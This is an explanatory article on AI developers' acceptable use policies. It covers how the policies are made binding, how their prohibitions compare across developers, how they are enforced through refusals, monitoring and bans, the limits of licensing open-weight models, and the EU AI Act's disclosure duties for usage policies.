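# Acceptable use policies of AI developers

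## What an acceptable use policy is and what developers forbid

An acceptable use policy (AUP), or usage policy, is a developer's binding list of things that people may not do with its AI models. OpenAI has one for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini, Meta for its Llama models and xAI for Grok. The lists cover serious crimes such as making child sexual abuse material, but also cheating on coursework, betting real money and training a rival model.

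Developers write these rules because a general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and fit into many products. The same model can draft a sermon or a phishing email. Laws deal with some of the bad uses, and the developer alone decides what else to forbid. How far a company can govern the use of AI in this way depends first on the rules it has written, and these rules are quite different from one developer to another.

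### Where the idea came from

Acceptable use policies are older than AI. Klyman (2024) points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that website operators, employers and schools have long had them for their services and machines. One of the closest parallels is the 3D printer in a public library, which can also produce almost anything. Libraries have forbidden patrons to print ghost guns (untraceable home-made firearms), sex toys and swastikas.

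OpenAI at first vetted its customers' applications. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that it prohibited tweet and Instagram generators, and it required developers to register their applications until November 2022. After that it relied on monitoring, and in February 2023 it merged its rules into a single set.

Monitoring works, to the extent it does, for closed models, which users reach only through servers run by the developer or its partners. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them on their own computer, so the developer has no account to suspend. For these models, researchers and lawyers turned to software licensing. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, date the idea to 2018. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues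 (2022) made the fullest case for it in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, which first circulated in 2020.

Contractor and colleagues reasoned that companies were publishing ethical guidelines nobody could enforce, legislators were slow, and a developer worried about misuse could do little except withhold the model, as OpenAI had partly done with GPT-2. A licence offered a middle option, because whoever owns the rights in a model can let others copy it on condition that they avoid listed uses. A licensee who breaks the condition risks claims for breach of contract and infringement of the owner's rights. Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that this puts the burden of enforcement on the owner, who has to be ready to go to court.

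The best-known behavioural-use licences are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, McDuff and colleagues counted 209 repositories under a RAIL in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, which was 24% of all repositories with a licence. The count overstates how many developers chose the restrictions themselves, because much of the growth came from the image generator Stable Diffusion and its offshoots, and people who publish a modified version of a RAIL model have to pass the restrictions on. By downloads, RAILs ranked only fourth among licence types.

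### How a list of rules becomes binding

A developer can put its restrictions in its terms of service, in the model's licence, or in a standalone policy that the terms or licence refer to. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's study, fifteen used their terms of service (including the image generator Midjourney), five used a licence (including Meta, for Llama 2) and ten had a standalone policy.

A contract can include a separate policy by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between the company and the user, and a clause in them states that "they include our Acceptable Use Policy". Anyone who accepts the terms also accepts the policy, even if they haven't read it.

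An open-weight model may not be tied to its developer's usage policy. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Qwen models, has a usage policy on its website, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no reference to it in the models' documentation or licences. Most Qwen models come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights with no conditions on use. Someone who downloads Qwen has therefore arguably not agreed to Alibaba's policy.

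### One request, four documents

A user who asks a chatbot for a fake news article in which a real candidate takes bribes breaks an agreement with the developer, the acceptable use policy (AUP). Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current text took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids users from generating false information about candidates, and the company reserves the right to warn users who do so, limit their access or close their accounts.

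A model card is an information sheet that developers publish with a model to describe its intended uses, limits and known risks. It might list political disinformation as "out of scope", but a user who ignores that does not break any agreement, because a model card is not a contract and terms of service rarely mention model cards.

A model behaviour policy covers how the chatbot should respond, such as whether it should write the article or refuse. Developers enforce it by training the model to refuse or by filtering its output. The chatbot's response does not determine whether the user has broken the AUP. A user who requests the article has still broken it even if the chatbot writes the article. Anthropic's rules on impersonation allow plainly labelled satire, so a user who asks for it has done nothing wrong, even if the chatbot refuses. Anthropic states that running into a block does not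 by itself indicate a violation.

Developers can also change their restrictions for particular customers through private contracts. A company that builds fake news detectors might need thousands of fake articles to test them on, and could ask the developer for permission to generate them. OpenAI grants named partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for government customers. The public usually sees only the general policy. Klyman warns that regulators can therefore be misled about which uses a developer actually permits.

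### Counting the prohibitions

Klyman's 2024 study was the first systematic count of what AUPs contain. For each developer, Klyman looked for use restrictions in the terms of service, then in the main model's licence, then in any document these referred to. This search found 30 policies, as they stood in April 2024. Klyman read them line by line and created a category for each distinct forbidden use, 127 in all. Klyman then scored each policy 1 for every category it named explicitly, in near-identical wording, and 0 for the rest.

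Misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, as did harassment or abuse. Harm to children, including sexual abuse material, appeared in 21. Fewer policies covered political content (9), weapons (7), surveillance (7) or plagiarism (4). The number of categories in each policy also varied widely. Anthropic's policy covered 69, those of OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere 46 each, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, which makes the Falcon models, 6.

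More developers name misinformation than child abuse material, and Klyman suggests this may be because some care more about political and reputational risk than about harm or legal liability. I would not put much weight on that comparison alone, but the lawful uses below give it more weight.

All 30 policies forbid illegal content, which almost everywhere includes child sexual abuse material, even if a policy doesn't name it. Misinformation is mostly legal, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to name it. Omissions are therefore more informative when the conduct is legal. For example, nine startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, prohibited campaigning, lobbying or similar political uses, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

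A developer with a long list of prohibited uses is not necessarily strict. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 prohibited categories against 20 for closed ones, although they have far less control over users. Klyman offers three explanations: many open developers copy the long standard list in the RAILs, the sample excludes open developers with no policy, and a ban has little downside for a developer that cannot enforce it.

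### How alike are the policies?

Klyman compared policies in pairs using the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of the 127 categories on which two policies have the same mark, either both 1 or both 0. Here is an invented example with five categories.

| Category | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harassment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
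| Weapons | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Surveillance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plagiarism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B match on three of five categories, a score of 0.6, because neither prohibits weapons, surveillance or plagiarism. They have no prohibitions in common. C and D also score 0.6, but they share three prohibitions.

With 127 categories the effect is larger. The Technology Innovation Institute's policy had 6 prohibitions, and the policy of Together, an American developer, had 7. Even if they shared no prohibitions, the two policies would differ on 13 categories and match on 114, a score of 0.90. The high similarity Klyman reports between them therefore mostly reflects how short they are.

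Low scores are more informative. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against those of AI21 Labs, Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI, so it differed from each on more than 50 categories. Amazon Web Services distributed models from all seven companies and would have had to apply several substantially different sets of rules to honour every company's list.

### Rules against competitors

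Some prohibitions protect the developer's business. In Klyman's sample, 16 developers forbade customers from using their models to build a competing service, and another 6 forbade training other models on the outputs. Open-weight developers have similar terms, such as the extra conditions Meta's Llama 2 licence set for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

OpenAI has since made its rule much more detailed. From 20 November 2026, customers may not use its models to write training data, grade answers or build practice tasks for any model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents this as a clarification of existing restrictions. The company says the rule is for safety, because training on its outputs can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That explains only part of the rule, since the ban covers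 any model meant to replace an OpenAI product, however strong its safeguards, and no others.

Anthropic forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without its authorisation. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, is the current policy for Grok and forbids developing anything that competes with the company "directly or indirectly".

### What developers have added and dropped since 2024

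Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, collected the terms of five providers in November 2025 and checked them against 15 broad headings. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. Anthropic's full coverage is partly due to the method, since the researchers took the headings from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents. The counts also don't reflect how detailed the terms were. Google covered its 10 headings with only a few clauses each, and its rules were scattered over several documents, so users could struggle to tell which applied.

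Most open-weight models have no AUP. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a reference to an AUP for 106 of them, or 21.2%. Another 19.2% were Qwen models, which have a policy that was not referenced. The policies for Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion all forbid harm, law-breaking and deceit, but their other restrictions differ. DeepSeek's policy also restricts military use, and Gemma's restricts sexually explicit content. Llama 4's includes a clause on interaction with third-party tools, which is not among the 22 kinds of clause that McDuff and colleagues found in Llama 2 and six other licences.

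The current texts of three closed-model developers differ even on common uses:

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news article about a candidate | Forbids deceit and election interference | Forbids false information about candidates | Has no election clause, but forbids defamation |
| Open campaigning or lobbying | Forbids | Has no general ban | Has no specific clause |
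| Conventional weapons | Forbids | Forbids | Names only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons |
| Sexual fiction about adults | Has no general ban | Forbids | Has no general ban |
| High-stakes decisions about people | Requires human review | Requires qualified human review and disclosure | Forbids automated decisions |

The row on campaigning reflects a change in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from all political campaigning and lobbying. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company narrowed the ban to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters, explaining that the blanket rule had got in the way of policy research and civic education. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the November 2026 text no longer has the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting either.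 OpenAI still forbids campaigning, so Anthropic would accept a candidate's honest fundraising letter but OpenAI would not.

Anthropic has loosened other rules too. In 2023 it prohibited businesses from automating decisions about credit, jobs and housing. It now allows Claude to make recommendations in these areas if a qualified person reviews them and the people affected know that AI was involved. It has also removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses and dropped its ban on gambling.

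Most of the additions follow new capabilities and new kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) cites state media outlets and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company gathered its rules on such campaigns into one section, which also forbids filling the web with fake independent sources to influence search engines and AI answers. If Claude controls dangerous machinery without a human approving each action, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment, and limits on things like speed and force must not depend on the model. Another new clause forbids sustained, needless cruelty towards the models. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024. It now requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement work, and for services that resell direct access to its models.

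xAI's main addition came after a scandal. In November 2025 Davidson and colleagues found no clause in its terms specifically on non-consensual intimate images of adults. From late December, Grok users generated thousands of sexualised images of women and children, many from ordinary photographs. The text in force since August 2026 forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons".

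## How the rules are enforced, and where enforcement fails

SpaceXSI's ban on nudifying real people matters only if the company can find users who break it and act against them. A developer's ability to do that depends mostly on whether the model runs on servers the developer controls.

### From refusal to ban

Developers of closed models start enforcing their policies before anyone uses the model, by trying to build the policies into it. Klyman notes that OpenAI removed some erotic material from GPT-4's training data because it violated the usage policies, and trained the model to refuse requests for illicit advice. Training a model to refuse can also make it reject harmless requests as violations, so Anthropic tested Claude 3 for this error.

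Developers can then add filters that block either a request or an answer. These are usually classifiers, separate programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden.

People can circumvent technical safeguards of both kinds, so developers also monitor accounts. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan what ChatGPT users write and how they behave. One method, hash-matching, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. When a system flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the exchange and the surrounding conversation, since software can miss the user's intent. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation. If OpenAI concludes that someone poses an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

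OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists sanctions that include warnings, limits on access or sharing, and, at the most severe, termination of the account. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation and the user's record. After a ban, it tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, but OpenAI says only that it "may" notify them of its reasons.

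Refusals and monitoring serve different purposes. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. This looks like ordinary office work, but the reports' content helped OpenAI identify what it considered a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

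Some leads come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the tip that led OpenAI to a Cambodian network running investment and romance scams.

Enforcement gets harder when customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, because the cloud company would need different filters to apply each developer's rules. In 2024 Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built such filters.

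### What developers disclose

Public information about enforcement is patchy. Klyman reports findings from the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score AI companies on what they disclose. Of 14 developers, 10 disclosed some detail about enforcement, 8 said whether users could appeal, and 7 said whether they gave users reasons.

Even these numbers make enforcement look better than it is, because the 2024 edition kept the scoring rules of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Under those rules, a developer could earn the point for giving reasons for enforcement by disclosing that it gave none, or that it did not enforce its policy at all. Google disclosed that it had never taken action against anyone under its generative AI policy.

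The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored 13 companies. The average score had fallen from 58 points out of 100 to about 41, although some of the questions were also stricter. The 2025 index replaced the questions on appeals and reasons with others, including one on enforcement statistics, so it does not directly update the counts of 8 and 7.

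The 13 companies scored relatively well on acceptable use policies, averaging 69%. But all of them earned the points for two of the five questions, which cover only who may use the model and for what. On the other three, which cover the enforcement process, enforcement statistics and regional differences in the rules, the companies together earned 19 of 39 possible points. Anthropic earned all three points and Meta earned none.

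Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The figures below come from Anthropic's updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic doesn't say why. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or someone may have opened accounts in bulk. The company also doesn't break the total down by type of violation. It bans people for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on which countries may use Claude, so the total may include both people who signed up from an unsupported country and people who wrote malware.

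Appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake. It overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about 3% of those appealed, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11%. The number of mistaken bans could be much higher, because only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal. Some people who were wrongly banned presumably switched to a competitor instead of appealing.

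OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page doesn't give a total for banned accounts, but it does count reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic made 15,079. The gap doesn't show which company is stricter, since it could come from the number of users, the kinds of files they upload or how hard each company looks.

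The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires some further figures, but these are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Adding up the actions therefore doesn't give the number of people OpenAI suspended.

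Both companies also publish case studies of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described, among other cases, a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Anthropic found state-aligned groups and spyware vendors building surveillance systems with Claude between January and July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In one case, a single subscriber had used Claude to do the engineering work for an entire surveillance platform.

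These cases are good evidence that the companies investigate organised abuse and ban at least some of the people behind it. They reveal little about how much abuse there is, because the companies publish only a selection of the cases they catch. Anthropic's investigators succeeded in finding the surveillance platform, but only after Claude had done much of the work on it.

The share of violations that go unnoticed is unknown. An outside researcher could estimate it by deliberately sending forbidden requests and counting how many go undetected, but this would normally break the policy.

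### Why open-weight models are different

When people run a model on their own computers, the developer can't see their requests or the model's answers. It can still train the model to refuse prohibited requests before releasing it, but after that the developer depends on the licence and on the courts to enforce it.

A developer's claims for infringement and for breach of contract, the two that Contractor and colleagues expected it to have, are both shaky. Copyright requires a human author, and a model's weights are numbers produced by an automated training process. Chae and colleagues therefore think weights are less likely than ordinary software code to qualify for copyright, although no court has settled the question.

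Without copyright, the developer needs a contract, which requires the user's agreement. Someone who downloads a file from a public website may never have clicked "accept". American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a site merely links to, unless the user knew about them or had clear notice.

The problem gets worse when users redistribute a model. Suppose Alice downloads a model under a RAIL, modifies it and gives it to Bob, who uses it for fraud. Alice had to pass the restrictions on to Bob, but according to a legal analysis cited by Klyman, she has no duty to enforce them, and the original developer cannot sue Bob for breaking them. Copyright would matter here because it binds even people who never agreed to a license. If the weights have no copyright, the developer may have no claim against Bob. The police could still pursue him for fraud, but many uses that developers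 forbid are legal.

Developers have used such licences despite these doubts. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face and reported behavioural-use licences on 12.1% of models and open-source licences on 61.5%. These must be percentages of the almost 650,000 repositories that had a licence, because 61.5% of 1.7 million would be more than a million. So roughly 79,000 repositories, less than 5% of the total, had a behavioural-use licence.

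McDuff and colleagues describe this as growing adoption. The number has nearly doubled from the 41,700 they counted in January 2024, but as a share of licensed repositories it has halved, from 24%. If they sorted licences the same way both times, open-weight developers as a group are moving towards licences without use restrictions.

Nobody knows how many people obey the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect that a product contains particular code, but a behavioural-use clause restricts what people do with the product. A hospital and a stalker could run the same face recognition model, and a scanner would give the same result for both. The researchers suggest public forums for reporting violations, and technical methods for tracing a model or its outputs back to their source. Tracing would help a developer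 prove that an output came from its model, but someone would still have to notice the violation.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has moved away from restrictions. It released its V3 model under a licence with behavioural-use clauses, then released R1 under the MIT licence, a short open-source licence with no conditions on use. Chae and colleagues say the restricted licence still covers DeepSeek's main models, but McDuff and colleagues cite R1's licence file, which is stronger evidence. Stable Diffusion switched from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one, but later switched back. McDuff and colleagues think developers are unsure about clauses that no court has tested.

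### Who carries the responsibility?

Critics object that acceptable use policies move the blame for harm from the company that built the model to the person who used it. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of the model. Klyman thinks it reasonable to hold someone responsible for maliciously using a model to spread self-harm content, but much less reasonable to hold a vulnerable person responsible when they turn to a chatbot for help.

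The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. In its November 2025 answer in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company argued that Raine had violated its terms, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm.

A user's contractual duty to follow a rule against self-harm mainly helps the company in court, so I think the objection succeeds for users in crisis, even if it fails for scammers and spyware vendors. The rule arguably also gives the developer a reason to build protections. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people in distress to crisis services, and in rare cases it alerts parents who have linked their account to their child's. But those protections would be just as useful if the user had no contractual duty.

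Closer monitoring would put more of the enforcement work on the developer and somewhat reduce users' privacy. Companies would have to read more conversations, including those of people who had done nothing wrong, and a data breach would expose more conversations.

### Researchers and other legitimate users

Safety researchers often have to request forbidden content to find out whether a model will produce it. A developer that enforces its policy mechanically will ban them along with other users who request that content. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers with acceptable use policies, none of which had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against safety research.

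The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a public promise not to punish research done in good faith. Wan and colleagues now score companies on whether they disclose their policy on legal action against outside evaluators. Researchers need more than a promise not to sue, though, because a ban can end a project without any lawsuit.

Developers can answer that a scammer could claim to be a researcher, which is a good reason to require some evidence of good faith. They can also answer that they already make exceptions for people they trust. This argument is weaker, because a company that chooses which researchers get exceptions can leave out those it expects to be critical.

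Blanket bans also restrict useful work outside research. Llama 2's policy prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery that present a risk of death or injury, but did not define "heavy machinery". Klyman points out that a robotics company could plausibly have broken this rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. Bans on drug-related content can affect charities that give safety advice to people who use drugs, and bans on sexual content prevent sex workers from using a chatbot to deal with abusive clients.

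A developer can decline to enforce a rule in such cases, but the robotics company would still depend on Meta's goodwill. Narrower rules, like the one that replaced Anthropic's general ban on campaigning, are a better solution, though they take more effort to write than a copied list.

### Do people comply when nobody is watching?

The main reply to doubts about enforcement is that rules can work without it. Klyman argues that businesses will probably follow even the policies of open-weight models, because breaking them carries a legal risk. A bank's lawyers, for example, won't approve a product that breaches a licence, even if the developer is unlikely to find out. Klyman also argues that most individuals don't want to generate forbidden content anyway.

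This is plausible for established companies, because even a small chance of a lawsuit can put them off, even if they aren't certain that a court would enforce the licence. But this is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured compliance. The threat of a lawsuit also offers little protection against the people who worry developers most, since a criminal network that already risks prison has no reason to fear a claim for breach of licence.

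Legal caution can also lead companies to avoid restricted models. Klyman suggests that a company's lawyers may recommend a model without use restrictions. Such models now include DeepSeek's R1 and most of Alibaba's Qwen models.

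## How EU law made usage policies a disclosure item

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to give their usage policies to companies that build products with their models. Developers still decide what a policy forbids and whether to have one at all.

### The duty to hand over the policy

Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document each model they put on the EU market. Some of this documentation goes to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, but only on request. Developers must also inform downstream providers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own AI systems, even if those companies don't ask.

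Two annexes set out the minimum contents. Annex XI, for the authorities, includes how the developer trained the model and how much computing power and energy this took. Annex XII, for downstream providers, focuses on what they need to integrate the model, such as its input and output formats. Both list "the acceptable use policies applicable", but neither defines the term or sets minimum content for the policies.

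According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were already on the market.

### How the Code of Practice lost its list

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign and follow to show that they meet the Act's duties. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote it, and they began by trying to fix what a usage policy should contain. Their first draft, of November 2024, required ten elements:

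- the policy's purpose
- its scope
- the model's main intended uses and users
- permitted uses
- forbidden uses
- security rules for users
- how and why the developer monitors use, and what this means for privacy
- how it warns and suspends users
- when it closes accounts
- an acknowledgement by downstream providers that they have read and accepted the policy

Three of the ten (monitoring, suspension and account closure) concern enforcement, about which developers still publish little.

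The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, December 2024) kept all ten elements but softened some. Developers would have to explain their monitoring only if they did any, and would not have to list forbidden uses that the Act itself bans.

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), dated 11 March 2025, replaced the list with one line in a new Model Documentation Form. On that line, the developer provides a link to its policy, attaches a copy or indicates that none exists. The final Code of July 2025 has the same wording.

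The experts published no specific reason. In their joint introduction to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the Code, and had received 336 submissions on the previous draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) also attributes the changes to feedback in general.

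The list may have been removed because it went further than the law. The annexes require developers to pass on whatever policy applies, but they don't require that policy to have ten parts. The experts described the Act's provisions as their main guide, but they had also written this in December, when the list was still included.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, objected more broadly to the third draft, complaining that developers would have to publish little more than their contact details.

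The change matters most for developers with thin policies. The second draft would have required signatories to add rules on suspending users if their policies had none, but a two-sentence policy is enough under the final Code.

### What the form asks for

The form's "Use" part has six rows. The final version, in Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, assigns them as follows.

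| Row | What the developer enters | Authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | A link, a copy or a statement that none exists | On request | Yes |
| Intended uses | Either the intended uses or the restricted and prohibited ones | On request | Yes |
| Type of AI system | Either systems the model can be built into or systems it should not be built into | On request | Yes |
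| Technical means, hardware and software (three rows) | What the model needs in order to work in another product | No | Yes |

Since the second row offers a choice, a developer can write 200 words about translation and programming and list the prohibitions only in its policy. If the developer has no policy, a downstream provider may learn nothing about uses the developer would object to.

Downstream providers can ask for more information if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act. Signatories have 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances, and may protect trade secrets. The AI Office sets the deadlines for its own requests.

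Signatories must keep the form up to date and store old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. The third draft had counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal, which would usually have meant storing them for longer. The archive may not preserve old usage policies, because a developer can enter a link to its policy instead of attaching a copy. In 2035, a link entered in 2025 will lead to whatever policy is on the website by then, so only an attached copy would reliably show the 2025 rules.

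The Code encourages developers to publish the completed form but does not require it. This matters little for the usage policy, which most large developers already publish on their websites. A bigger gap is that the form has no row for the private exceptions developers grant to particular customers. The AI Office can request additional information it needs for its work, but it would have to know to ask about these exceptions.

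OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Article 53 also applies to developers that did not sign, but they have to show compliance another way.

### The one compulsory prohibition

The Code's transparency and copyright chapters, which are meant for all general-purpose developers, contain one prohibition that signatories must impose on their users. Peukert and Castets-Renard drafted it as Measure 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, which requires signatories to forbid copyright-infringing uses in their usage policy, terms or an equivalent document.

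Infringement is illegal anyway, so the ban mainly gives the developer a contractual reason to act against a user. The same measure requires technical safeguards to stop the model from reproducing protected training material. These safeguards probably protect authors more than the ban does, since they don't depend on users having read the policy.

Signatories that release a model under a free and open-source licence need only alert users in the model's documentation that infringing uses are prohibited. Requiring the licence itself to ban those uses could have conflicted with its open-source status, which the AI Act gives developers good reason to preserve.

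### Can a licence restrict uses and still count as open source?

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties, so they don't have to give anyone a usage policy. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model without charge, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and usage. Models with "systemic risk" do not qualify, and the Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

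Behavioural-use licences restrict use, so they may not qualify for the exemption. The Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025, which are not legally binding but form the basis for its enforcement. Some restrictions clearly disqualify a licence, including limits to non-commercial use and conditions based on the number of users, like those in Llama 2's licence.

The guidelines are less clear about restrictions meant to prevent harm. One paragraph allows no limits on use beyond requirements to credit the developer and to keep comparable terms when passing the model on. Another allows specific, safety-oriented restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

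Together, these paragraphs suggest that a developer can forbid people to build biological weapons with its model and keep the exemption. A ban on sexually explicit fiction would be harder to defend, and a ban on training rival models harder still, because it protects the developer's business. The long standard list in the Responsible AI Licenses probably contains some clauses that are easy to defend and some that are hard to defend. A cautious developer who wants the exemption therefore has a reason to shorten the list or drop it, as DeepSeek did with R1.

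Under the guidelines, the usage information that exempt developers must publish covers at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and how to integrate it. This minimum does not include the usage policy, so if a Qwen model qualifies for the exemption, Alibaba can continue to keep its policy on a website without mentioning it in the model's documentation.

### An example: screening job applicants

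A firm might build a tool on Claude that ranks job applicants for employers. The firm would learn from Anthropic's usage policy that hiring recommendations require human review and disclosure, so a tool that rejected people automatically would break the policy. The form also describes the kinds of data Anthropic used to train the model, where the data came from and how Anthropic processed it.

Bias is an obvious danger in a hiring tool, but the firm does not automatically learn what Anthropic did to detect biases in the training data, because that row of the form is for the authorities only. The firm can ask, and Anthropic has to answer within 14 days if the firm needs the information to comply with the Act.

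The AI Act classes tools that filter job applications as high-risk. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, the firm will have to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of any data it trains the tool on, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Following Anthropic's policy does not fulfil these duties. For example, a reviewer who spends two seconds approving each ranking might satisfy a loosely worded usage policy, but would be unlikely to count as effective oversight.

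If the firm trains the model further on past applications, it usually won't take over Anthropic's duties as well. Under the guidelines, that happens only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

The outcome may be different if a developer's policy rules out use in hiring altogether. Article 25 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, deals with companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider has to help them with information and technical access unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system.

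A ban in a usage policy could plausibly serve as such a statement. The developer would then have to give less help to a firm that ignored the ban, and the firm would still have all the duties of a high-risk provider. But Article 25 refers to finished systems such as chatbots, so a developer that supplies only a model could not use it to avoid Article 53.

### Rules outside the EU

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services require companies to act as well as to inform. A company that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must respond, for instance by warning the user or by restricting or ending the service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic do similar things under their own policies, but the Chinese duty covers only illegal uses.

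In the United States, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House in July 2023 that they would report publicly on the suitable and unsuitable uses of their new models. This promise offers the public more information than the EU's form does, but the companies faced no specific penalty for breaking it.

Most governments that restrict general-purpose AI have, like the developers, focused on what people do with it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. It lists 127 prohibitions, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. The count includes guidance and bills that have not passed, and only about half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law.

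A regulator can test for a capability, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, before a model is released, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it and someone has noticed. For 56% of the 127 prohibitions, Schwab and colleagues found no indication of who would detect a breach. Where they found a detection mechanism, it was most often the regulated company monitoring itself. Governments that rely on such bans therefore depend on much the same monitoring as the developers' own policies do.

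### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their yearly sales for failing to meet their duties.

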